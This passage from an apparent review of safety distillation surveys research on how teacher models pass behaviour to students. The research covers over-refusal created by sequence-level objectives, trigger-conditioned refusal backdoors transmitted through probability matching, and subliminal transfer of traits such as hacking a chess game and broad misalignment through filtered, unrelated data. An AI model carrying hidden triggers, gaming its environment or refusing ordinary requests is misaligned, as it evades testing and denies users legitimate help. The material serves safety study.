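D(target‖student) = −log α + D(target‖student's own acceptable answers).

The first term is the change needed to stop giving unacceptable answers, and the second is the extra change needed to give acceptable answers the way the teacher does. If α is 0.2, the first term is 1.61 nats. Suppose 90% of the student's acceptable answers would have been short, 90% of the teacher's are long, and there is no other difference between them. The second term then adds 1.76 nats, which more than doubles the total.

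*ThinkSafe* acknowledges that a larger divergence doesn't by itself mean worse performance. But its experiments show that reasoning can decline sharply even when the teacher is no bigger than the student. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 percentage points on reasoning tests after training on safety data written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. When the roles were reversed, the DeepSeek model's average safety failure rate fell by 14.3 points, but its reasoning also got worse.

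Other results for teacher-written answers vary just as widely. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 39.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, even though a classifier had filtered them. The rate fell to 1.3% after training on a different dataset, for which a large model wrote reasoning guided by a written policy and a judge model picked the best 1,000 examples. The datasets differ in too many ways to credit the policy for the difference. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers from two strong teachers lowered attack success much more than training it on its own answers did, on all four safety benchmarks. So a strong teacher's text can make a student safer, and the losses in the multilingual study don't generalize to every dataset and student.

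### Answers that are right for one model and wrong for another

A policy can require a model to answer when it knows the answer and to admit when it doesn't. The reference model's answers show only the result of applying that rule to what the reference knows. Suppose the reference knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, answers those correctly and declines the other 20, while the student knows only 50 of the 80. The reference has made no mistakes, but 30 of the examples train the student to assert something it doesn't know. If the two models swapped roles, 30 examples would train the student to decline questions it could have answered.

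Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, gave an early warning about bluffing. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and the share written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Imitating a narrow skill worked far better, as training on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling the test raised the score to 27%.

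The students also became less toxic and learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. This is partly good news for a safety update, since refusing takes less knowledge than answering a factual question. But a reviewer who judges by tone could easily miss the accompanying errors.

Later work supports the warning and explains it more precisely. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in its unfamiliar training examples. Developers can therefore influence what the model does when it lacks knowledge by changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know." *Stick to What You Know* (2026) limited the training answers to what the base model already knew, which reduced measured hallucination and preserved the model's broad capabilities.

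A learned habit of guessing may be only part of the explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a model that learned that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it the same kind of fact about a code-like name had no such effect. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things, so training on an answer beyond the student's knowledge can also damage what the student already knew.

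In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat each trivia question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct. They then trained the model to answer the known questions and decline the rest. On new questions, it declined about 43% of those it knew. This rose to 61% with labels based on what Mistral-7B knew and 81% with labels based on what Baichuan2-7B knew. The model also gave fewer wrong answers, 1.7% of the total with Baichuan's labels compared with 6.0% with its own, but overall it was less often right about whether to answer. The other models' labels included many "I don't know" responses. Some of the extra caution must come from the number of refusals in the training data, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of attaching refusals to the wrong questions.

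The same mismatch could apply to judgment. To discuss an extremist's appeal safely, a model has to recognize which details are harmless. A student model may learn to write such a discussion without learning to recognize them. Gemma's answer about Hitler looks like an example, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Privacy, stereotyping and refusal in reasoning models

Many small reasoning models are trained this way. DeepSeek, for example, made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning smaller models on text generated with its larger R1 model, including long passages of reasoning. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that an R1-distilled model hallucinated markedly more than its baseline in tasks involving software tools. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found more hallucination after distillation alone, but generally less after fine-tuning followed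 by reinforcement learning. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), whose methods include matching probabilities token by token, attributes some of its students' invented facts to overconfidence that the teacher had acquired in reinforcement learning.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of behavior in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, comparing reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families. The distilled models changed in several directions, as these averages in percent show.

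| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Private details leaked, after three examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 |
| Private details leaked, after three examples of disclosing | 96.53 | 49.70 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions encouraging bias in general | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 |
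| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.52 | 8.15 |

The privacy test put personal details such as addresses and card numbers in the prompt and then asked for them. Distilled models did better than models that learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But a developer who checked only privacy would have missed that stereotyping more than doubled. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%.

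A general increase in caution can't explain the pattern. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a simple theoretical model that helps to see why. Let R be the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and S the probability that it declines a hazardous one. In their model,

log(R / (1 − R)) + log(S / (1 − S)) = K,

where K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. If R and S are both 90% and K stays fixed, raising S to 95% by making the model more cautious lowers R to 81%. A teacher can change the student's overall caution, its K, or both. The distilled models in the table refused far more ordinary moral questions but fewer questions about events they couldn't know of, so they didn't simply move toward refusal. Their ability to tell when to refuse seems to have changed differently from one subject to another,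 which a single K can't capture.

Kini and colleagues compared the distilled models with instruction-tuned ones and not with R1, so we can't tell from their results how much of this came from the teacher. Some of the differences may also predate the distillation, because the baselines aren't always the models the students were built from. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but its baseline was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was trained differently.

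Kini and colleagues propose KL divergence from the baseline as a warning sign for such changes. For that 1.5-billion-parameter student, the divergence was about 357 nats on neutral toxicity prompts and 27 on ordinary moral questions. But average toxicity barely rose across the distilled models, while the share of moral questions refused rose from almost zero to nearly a third. Divergence adds up over tokens, so long passages of reasoning can make it large even when the final answer is much the same.

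## Matching the reference model's probabilities

A developer who can run the reference model, rather than just read its replies, can train the student on the reference model's next-token probabilities. Each example then contains more information about the reference model, including its faults, than a sampled answer does.

### Training on next-token distributions

In the simplest procedure, the teacher writes the training text. The developer gives it a prompt, and at each position t of its answer records the probabilities it gave to the possible next tokens. The student then reads the same prompt and answer and produces its own probabilities at each position. Training lowers the forward divergence between the two, added up over the answer:

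Σₜ D(Tₜ‖Sₜ)

Here Tₜ and Sₜ are the teacher's and student's distributions for token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Matching the teacher's probabilities pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as fine-tuning on the teacher's text alone, but with much less random variation. Suppose the teacher has a 0.1% chance of opening its answer to an ordinary prompt with a refusal. Among 3,000 sampled answers, about three would be refusals. A student that matches probabilities is trained on the 0.1% figure at the start of all 3,000.

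In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead, and the teacher gives its probabilities at each position of that text. After each update the student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. With the usual reverse divergence, the token-level objective is the average, over prompts and student answers, of

Σₜ D(Sₜ‖Tₜ)

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes three ways to compute each term. The exact method uses the whole vocabulary. The second takes less compute, keeping only the k tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability and rescaling both distributions to sum to one, as Shang and colleagues did with SafeLM. The third takes the least compute, using only the token the student generated and scoring it by log Tₜ − log Sₜ, which is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. This estimate is correct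 on average but noisy.

Safety researchers often prefer the reverse divergence. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that a student doesn't need to cover every answer the teacher might give, as long as it avoids answers that violate the policy.

The choice of direction also affects which behaviors the student learns quickly. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) work out how hard each direction pushes the score of a token v. Leaving out a factor that both share, the pushes are

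forward: T(v) − S(v)

reverse: S(v) × [log(T(v)/S(v)) + D(S‖T)]

In the earlier two-outcome case, the teacher refuses 90% of the time. If the student refuses half the time, the pushes toward refusal are similar, 0.40 for forward and 0.55 for reverse. If the student refuses only 0.1% of the time, the forward push rises to 0.90 and the reverse push falls to about 0.009. The reverse push is then about a hundred times weaker than the forward push because its formula multiplies by the student's small probability of refusing.

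Strauss and colleagues prove that when the student starts with a very small probability p for the right token, the number of updates it needs grows roughly as a power of 1/p in the reverse direction, but only as log(1/p) in the forward direction. The exponent in their bound is 1 for a two-token vocabulary but only about 0.08 for one of 150,000 tokens, so the theorem guarantees little for a real language model. Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a small model to complete programs using 96 library functions, nearly all released after the model. On prompts where the model initially gave the first token of the right function name a probability of 0.1% or less, forward training soon matched the teacher's success rate. Reverse training was much slower, even though they computed the reverse loss over the full vocabulary.

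Forward training works less well when the teacher is much more capable than the student. In the same researchers' mathematics experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter student's accuracy under forward training fell from 49.9% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher to 47.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Under reverse training, it stayed at about 51.5% with both teachers. Strauss and colleagues suggest that forward training pushes a small student to imitate reasoning it can't reliably carry out, while reverse training favors solutions it can already produce.

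### The future agreement bias

A developer can also compare the probabilities that the two models give to complete answers. This sequence-level objective is

D(S(y | x)‖T(y | x)) = average over student answers y of [log S(y | x) − log T(y | x)]

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so this number equals the token-level total above, but the two objectives lead to different updates. Token-level training treats the student's text as fixed and changes only the predictions at each position, while sequence-level training also changes which text the student writes. Sequence-level training can lower the total by making the student predict more like the teacher, or by steering it toward openings after which the two models already agree. Strauss and colleagues call the second effect the future agreement bias.

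They prove that a sequence-level update at any position is the same as a token-level update toward an altered teacher. The altered teacher gives each token v a probability proportional to

T(v) × exp(−F(v)),

where F(v) is the reverse divergence between the two models' continuations after v.

Suppose the teacher answers a harmless request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once one has begun, the student and teacher continue it identically, and F is zero. Answers are long and varied, and once one has begun, the models disagree by a total of 3 nats, so F is 3. The altered teacher's weights are then 0.8 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.04 for answering and 0.2 for refusing, so it refuses about 83% of the time (0.2 / 0.24). Even a disagreement of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens.

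If the student learns to answer exactly as the teacher does, F falls to zero and the target's refusal rate returns to 20%. But a student that has mostly stopped answering gets little training on answers, and a small student may be unable to match a large teacher's answers exactly. In this example, the target refuses more than half the time whenever the remaining disagreement F exceeds log 4, about 1.4 nats.

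Strauss and colleagues use an artificial task to show how slow the recovery can be. The student walks down a branching tree, choosing left or right at each level, and succeeds only if it always goes left. The teacher nearly always goes left, but if the first step was to the right, it chooses at random afterwards. An untrained student chooses at random everywhere, so it matches the teacher perfectly after a first step to the right but not after a first step to the left. They prove that a single sequence-level update can make the student almost certain to go right at the first step. The number of updates it then needs to recover grows exponentially with the square of the tree's depth. Token-level training never makes that wrong step more likely, and the number of updates it needs grows only slightly faster than linearly with the depth.

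The proof assumes a student whose probabilities at each point in the tree are separate parameters. A small neural network trained on a 15-level tree made the same initial mistake. It corrected its first step only after learning the later ones.

A student that matches a single teacher perfectly has the lowest possible loss, so the bias comes from training, but with several teachers it can be part of the target itself. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the distribution that minimizes the sequence-level loss to several teachers. This distribution weights each token's averaged probability by a sum over all possible continuations, which is small when the teachers go on to disagree. Suppose two equally weighted teachers each answer 80% of the time and refuse the other 20%. They refuse in identical words but write such different answers that the sum is 1 after a refusal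 begins and 0.1 after an answer begins. The ideal student then refuses 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 71% of the time, compared with 20% for each teacher.

The token-level and sequence-level objectives can differ by only one sum in the training code. When the developer uses the score log T − log S as a reward, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes, the token-level objective credits each token with its own score, while the sequence-level objective also adds the scores of all later tokens. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that this sum introduces length bias and high variance. A developer could therefore greatly change how often a student refuses by changing this sum, without changing the teacher or the prompts.

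### Over-refusal that the teacher didn't have

Strauss and colleagues tested this prediction on safety training. They took about 6,000 requests from a public collection, half harmful and half benign, with half of each kind worded like a jailbreak. In every prompt, they instructed the model to refuse the request if it considered it unsafe. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which refused 17.5% of the benign requests, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B, which initially refused more of them.

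Sequence-level training made the student refuse nearly every request, benign or harmful. Token-level training lowered its refusals of benign requests toward the teacher's rate and raised its refusals of harmful ones. This held for forward KL, reverse KL and a divergence that blends the two distributions. The results are averages over three runs of each method. The models, prompts and training settings were the same, so the over-refusal came from the objective. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have missed the over-refusal and judged the sequence-level student a success.

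The result also held for Gemma-3-4B with a 27-billion-parameter teacher, though the researchers had to reword the instruction for this pair. Under the original wording, the teacher refused 32% of benign requests and the student 10%, so even a faithful copy of the teacher would have refused more than the student did before. Under the new wording, the teacher refused 12% and the student started at 19.5%, so any increase had to come from the training, not from copying the teacher.

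Letting the models reason before answering delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. The teacher now refused 7.5% of benign requests, but the student again ended up refusing nearly all of them. When one user asked for the most effective way to exterminate computer viruses, the student reasoned that the question was safe and that it should answer, then refused.

The bias favors short, formulaic outputs whether or not they are desirable. In an arithmetic task, the same researchers let the models either work out a problem or call a calculator. The teacher called the calculator in 7.2% of its outputs, but the sequence-level student learned to call it almost every time and became more accurate than the teacher. Strauss and colleagues note that developers mostly use token-level objectives, so the over-refusal result applies to a less common method.

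Token-level training can still make a student too cautious if the teacher is. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one vision-language model as both teacher and student, with a written safety constitution only in the teacher's prompt. With the token-level reverse divergence, the student's safety score on one benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But on another benchmark, where a judge compared the student's answers with the original model's, its win rate for helpfulness was only 25%. A model as helpful as the original would score 50%.

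The constitution gave separate instructions for high-risk and manageable requests, so it didn't require refusing everything sensitive. But adding it to the prompt made the teacher's answers shorter and more cautious, and Wen and colleagues argue that the reverse divergence exaggerated this in the student. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and condemned the abusive ones, while the student declined to help. When the researchers added a forward term wherever the teacher was uncertain, the helpfulness win rate recovered to 46%, but the safety win rate fell from 65% to 51%, about level with the original model. Their pilot results don't include the prompted teacher's win rates, so it isn't clear how much of the helpfulness loss came from copying the teacher and how much came from the reverse divergence.

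*EOPSA* (2026) reports two problems in reasoning models when the teacher is the same model as the student, with refusal guidelines added to its prompt. The guidelines change the teacher's style, and the student copies that style along with the caution. The teacher's guidance also breaks down late in an answer if the student has already written a stretch of unsafe text, which fits the earlier concern about teachers that rarely have to back out of a harmful answer.

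### Copying only part of a teacher

If a teacher is good at refusing harmful requests but bad at everything else, the developer can limit what the student copies. *SafeSteer* does this with the over-refusing teacher mentioned earlier. To build this teacher, the researchers ran a model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and compared its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding that direction to the activations at one layer, for every token, makes the model refuse.

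They then looked for the vocabulary of refusal. The steered teacher wrote refusals to harmless prompts, and at each position the researchers noted which tokens had become much likelier than in the original model. They kept the 50 tokens that came up most often, which included words such as "sorry," "illegal" and "unethical." For training, the student wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. The loss compared the student and teacher only on those 50 tokens:

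Σ S(v) × log(S(v)/T(v)), summed over the 50 tokens v

So the student copies only part of the teacher's distribution, and only in some situations. It was trained on no harmless prompts, and the loss left out the teacher's probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary. The table shows the refusal rate on 805 harmless instructions and the average rate of unsafe answers on seven safety benchmarks, both in percent.

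| Model | Harmless requests refused: original | Teacher | Student | Unsafe answers: original | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.24 | 98.39 | 3.98 | 2.87 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.37 | 96.52 | 2.73 | 4.59 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.11 | 100.00 | 2.24 | 5.26 | 0.00 | 4.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.61 | 100.00 | 1.24 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 3.54 |

The method worked on the two Qwen students, whose unsafe answers fell by about two thirds while their refusals of harmless requests rose by less than two percentage points. The Llama students also avoided over-refusal, but they acquired little of the teacher's resistance to harmful requests, perhaps partly because they trained at a learning rate ten times lower. All four students trained on just 25 batches of prompts, so what looks like selective copying may partly be the result of copying little of the teacher's behavior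 overall.

The harmless test was also fairly easy. It used ordinary requests, such as asking who Larry Page is or how to clean a showerhead, and included no harmless requests that look dangerous, where over-refusal would probably appear first.

It is also unclear which restriction did more to prevent over-refusal. When the researchers removed the restriction to 50 tokens, scores on mathematics and coding fell for all four models, by up to four points at the lower sampling temperature, but they didn't report how often the models then refused harmless requests. Leaving harmless prompts out of training may have been enough to prevent over-refusal, though refusals learned on harmful prompts sometimes spread to harmless ones.

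The choice of tokens to match can also introduce new faults. When the researchers selected the 50 tokens from text generated by the original Llama-3-8B instead of by the steered teacher, most were line breaks and other formatting. The student learned to insert blank paragraphs instead of refusing, and its rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%. The teacher still refused reliably, but the selected tokens no longer captured what made its answers safe.

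### Broad knowledge and conditional refusals

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared what a teacher model passes on through its text with what it passes on through its probabilities. They gave each teacher one of two hidden properties. Some teachers were trained on the questions and answers of a multiple-choice benchmark. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse the user's request when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, but otherwise behaved normally. The researchers tested four triggers.

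The researchers passed each property on through four channels. The training text was either number sequences that the teacher had continued or the teacher's answers to ordinary questions. The student learned from either the text alone or the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in the text. None of the text contained benchmark questions, and the researchers gave the students no examples of the backdoor. The figures are percentages averaged over four students.

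| Measure | Original models | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Questions, text | Questions, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.25 | 29.42 | 28.15 | 31.06 | 31.06 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science) | 72.74 | 75.09 | 74.66 | 75.90 | 75.24 |
| Refusals with the strongest trigger | 0.75 | 1.12 | 5.00 | 1.12 | 57.50 |
| Refusals, average of four triggers | 2.19 | 2.12 | 9.91 | 1.31 | 31.03 |

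Average benchmark scores rose through every channel, but text barely transmitted the backdoor. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of prompts with a trigger, while students trained on their text refused no more often than the original models. The Gemma-4B student trained on its teacher's probabilities for ordinary questions refused 85.5% of prompts containing the strongest trigger and only 4% of the same prompts without it. It had learned the trigger condition as well as the refusal, so a test on ordinary prompts would have missed the backdoor.

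The contrast is large enough to hold despite some doubts about the benchmark results. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so a three-point gain is about six questions. The original models also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and most configurations ran only once. The ARC results for Qwen3-0.6B are stronger. Its score rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on answers from the benchmark-trained teacher, but fell slightly, to 49.2%, with an otherwise identical teacher that had not been trained on the benchmark. Some of this gain may be skill at the test's format rather than knowledge of science, because the benchmark-trained teacher had been trained to give single-letter answers. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, but benchmark training had made their teacher slightly less accurate, so there was little improvement to transfer.

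Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how widely each property affects the teacher's output. Benchmark training changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, so even text on other subjects carries traces of it. A backdoor affects the output only when its trigger appears, so if the trigger is never in the sampled text, the student has no examples of the backdoor to learn from. Probabilities can reveal a slight tendency to refuse even when the teacher seldom does.

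Two details support this explanation. The strongest trigger was made of pieces common in the training data, so the students would have seen the teacher react to parts of it. The backdoor had also left traces in the teachers' behavior on ordinary prompts. Without the trigger, the teachers rarely refused, but they gave each token of their standard refusal sentence a typical probability of 60% to 75%, compared with 1% to 4% in the original models of the same sizes.

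The students' refusals were also worded differently from the teacher's. A search found the teacher's standard sentence in none of the students' answers, including those of the Gemma student that refused 85.5% of the time. The students wrote generic apologies, claimed not to understand the question, or treated a harmless task as dangerous. Some pointed to the trigger and said it must be a typing error. The original models answered the same prompts, so the garbled wording alone doesn't account for the refusals. Anyone reading these refusals one at a time could easily mistake them for ordinary caution.

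### Could rare protective behavior be lost the same way?

A backdoor is a rare, conditional behavior that nobody wants in the student, but some protective behavior is also rare and conditional. A reference model might help with almost any chemistry question but stop when several individually harmless steps would together produce a weapon, or discuss medicines freely but warn about one dangerous combination. Mansurov and colleagues didn't test whether such behavior survives distillation, so what follows is an inference from their results and those of Strauss and colleagues.

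Text distillation would lose such behavior whenever the training prompts don't bring it out. If one prompt in 10,000 calls for a particular warning, a random set of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of containing no such prompt. Without an example from the teacher, the student might still give the warning if it already knew of the danger or had learned a broader habit of caution.

Matching probabilities would help if the teacher leans somewhat toward the protective response on nearby prompts, as the backdoored teachers did. It would help less with reverse KL, which only weakly raises the probability of responses the student is very unlikely to give. If the developer also compares only the student's most likely tokens, and the first word of the warning isn't among them, the teacher's preference for that word has no effect. Students trained with an equal mix of forward and reverse KL learned unlikely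 function names about as quickly as those trained with forward KL alone, so the mix might recover rare warnings too.

Protective behavior may survive distillation better than a backdoor, which ties refusal to an arbitrary cue. A good warning usually has a reason that the student may partly understand from pretraining, and many students have also had safety training of their own. But distillation can erode that training, as it did for the students trained on harmless instructions in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. The refusals they lost weren't rare, so the cause was probably forgetting rather than a lack of examples, but a rare behavior would be at risk from both.

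A direct test would be to train a teacher to give a specific warning in specific circumstances, distill it through the same four channels, and measure how often each student gives the warning when it should. In the meantime, a developer who knows which rare situations matter can add prompts for them to the training data. This is easier with an explicit policy that names those situations than with a reference model, whose rare behavior is found only if someone thinks to test for it.

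## Dispositions that pass through unrelated training data

A student model can pick up its teacher's preferences or readiness to cause harm from training data on an unrelated subject. Researchers call this subliminal learning or subliminal transfer. Adding prompts for the situations that matter therefore works only to the extent that what the student learns depends on the subject of its training data.

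The standard demonstration comes from Cloud and colleagues, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) repeats it with open models. The teacher is a model that is given a system prompt such as "You love cats" and continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any completion that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining completions. This copy, the student, then tends to name the teacher's favorite animal as its own. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), one student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training.

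More worrying traits transfer the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that cheats in a chess environment where the player can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games. The untrained model tried in 10.9%, and students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher or from randomly altered teachers tried in at most 7.3%. Another student learned part of a conditional rule, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none with a male name.

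Filtering by content can't stop this, because the numbers contain nothing about chess or French. Tracing the problem afterward is hard too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even a developer who noticed the odd behavior and found the training examples responsible wouldn't see what connects them.

### Shared weights, divergence tokens and steering

The oldest explanation starts from the fact that the teacher and student are nearly the same network. Cloud and colleagues gave an argument about gradients, which Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe as a pull toward the teacher. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's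 by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. One small step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student moves toward the teacher or stays put, whatever the input is about. If the two models started from different weights, the student's matrix would differ from the teacher's, and the student could also move away. This fits an observation Dubiński and colleagues cite, that a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The argument covers only one small step, though, and can't be used to predict which of the teacher's traits will show up in the student's behavior.

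Schrodi and colleagues instead looked for the signal in the data. A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same next token at most positions in a list of numbers. Their most likely choices differ at a few positions, and Schrodi and colleagues call the tokens there divergence tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer disappeared when they left these tokens out of the training loss. Zur and colleagues had attributed the transfer to "entangled" number tokens, whose probabilities rise and fall with that of a particular animal's name, but Schrodi and colleagues showed that transfer still occurs without them.

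Blank and colleagues asked what changes inside the student. For each trait they averaged the shift that the system prompt causes in the teacher's activations:

v(teacher) = average over prompts x of [h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

Here h is the vector of activations at a given layer. The researchers computed v(student) the same way, as the average shift in h that fine-tuning causes. The two vectors became increasingly aligned during training, while students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers showed almost no such alignment. Removing v(teacher) from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Undoing the student's shift along v(student) removed over half of the trait-related behavior. On this account, the student has learned to act as though someone were steering it with the teacher's vector.

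This also helps explain why only some traits transfer. Across 16 animals, those that steering could make the model prefer were mostly the ones that transferred to students (a correlation of 0.75), and the four that steering couldn't make it prefer never transferred. When teachers were steered with random vectors, their students learned those vectors too but acquired no recognizable trait. Adding a vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, which any reader can spot, but it also slightly changes unrelated outputs in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not these other changes, which only a similar model can pick up.

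These accounts mostly answer different questions. Divergence tokens are where the signal is in the text, the steering vector is what the student acquires from it, and shared weights are why the student can learn from it. The disagreements are about how much each explains. Blank and colleagues say the vector doesn't account for the whole effect, and Dubiński and colleagues found skills that it reproduces only in part. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary function that no model could have seen before. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text could predict 38% of the variation in the outputs, and the best single steering vector did about as well, at 39%. On inputs outside the range used for training, the student predicted 29% and the vector 11%. A student trained on just the sampled text learned only the answer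 format.

The role of the optimizer is also unsettled. The gradient argument above is about plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues got no transfer in language models with that method. They needed an optimizer such as Adam, which scales each parameter's updates separately and so keeps a few very large gradients from obscuring the weak signal. Other researchers they mention did get transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning it, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

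### A fragile effect?

Nief and colleagues think the transfer is an artifact of LoRA. It grew stronger and then weaker as they raised the rank, which sets how complex a change LoRA's added matrices can make. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues saw the same with full fine-tuning in three models.

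The effect also depended on the surrounding text. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. Switching on the added matrices only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

This is a good reason to doubt that number sequences would carry much into a model during a typical full training run. It is less reassuring for safety updates, many of which use LoRA because it costs less. A developer who tests with a different prompt would also miss a trait that appears only under the training prompt. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer in GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public. The studies in the rest of this section also trained LoRA or similar adapters, so none of them shows what full fine-tuning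 would do with more ordinary text.

### The teacher sets where, the data set how much

Askin and colleagues moved from numbers to the kind of text that developers train on. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). For each of the 12 combinations, they made a teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on 4,100 bad answers. In one medical advice example, a user who feels well on an antidepressant asks about stopping it, and the bad answer is to simply stop. The student was the same aligned model before that fine-tuning.

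The student then learned from the teacher on 240 harmless prompts about 29 topics. It either imitated the teacher's written answers, matched the teacher's full next-token probabilities on those answers, or learned on-policy, writing its own answers while the teacher only scored the tokens. A judge model removed any teacher answer that scored 60 or less out of 100 for alignment. The table shows the percentage of test answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned, averaged over all teachers and all 12 cells.

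| Model | Teacher | Student: written answers | Student: full probabilities | Student: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

The on-policy results are surprising because those students never trained on text the teacher wrote. To test whether the teacher was rewarding bad answers that the students occasionally produced themselves, the researchers had the judge delete misaligned answers before each update, which removed 15% to 20% of all answers. After three passes through the prompts, the students were about as misaligned as without the filter (37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen), so the teacher's scores on acceptable answers were enough to transmit the misalignment.

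These prompts are less clearly unrelated than lists of numbers. They use the same four tasks, and their topics include health, finance and sports, so an answer could pass the filter and still lean slightly toward recklessness. The experiments with mathematics problems are a stricter test. On a smaller set of cells, four Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the untrained student did so 6.7% of the time. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the harmless prompts reached 71.5%, while those trained on mathematics reached 31.8%, despite 6.25 times as many answers. In a further test with 2,000 problems, the teachers supplied only their probabilities for the dataset's own correct solutions, and the students still reached 21.8%. Askin and colleagues don't report how misaligned a student becomes when an ordinary teacher scores the same solutions, so some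 of that rise may come from the fine-tuning itself.

To separate the teacher's influence from that of the text, the experiment had one misaligned model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. The figures below are the percentages of misaligned answers from Qwen3-14B students.

| Teacher's bad cell | Writer's bad cell | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
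|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
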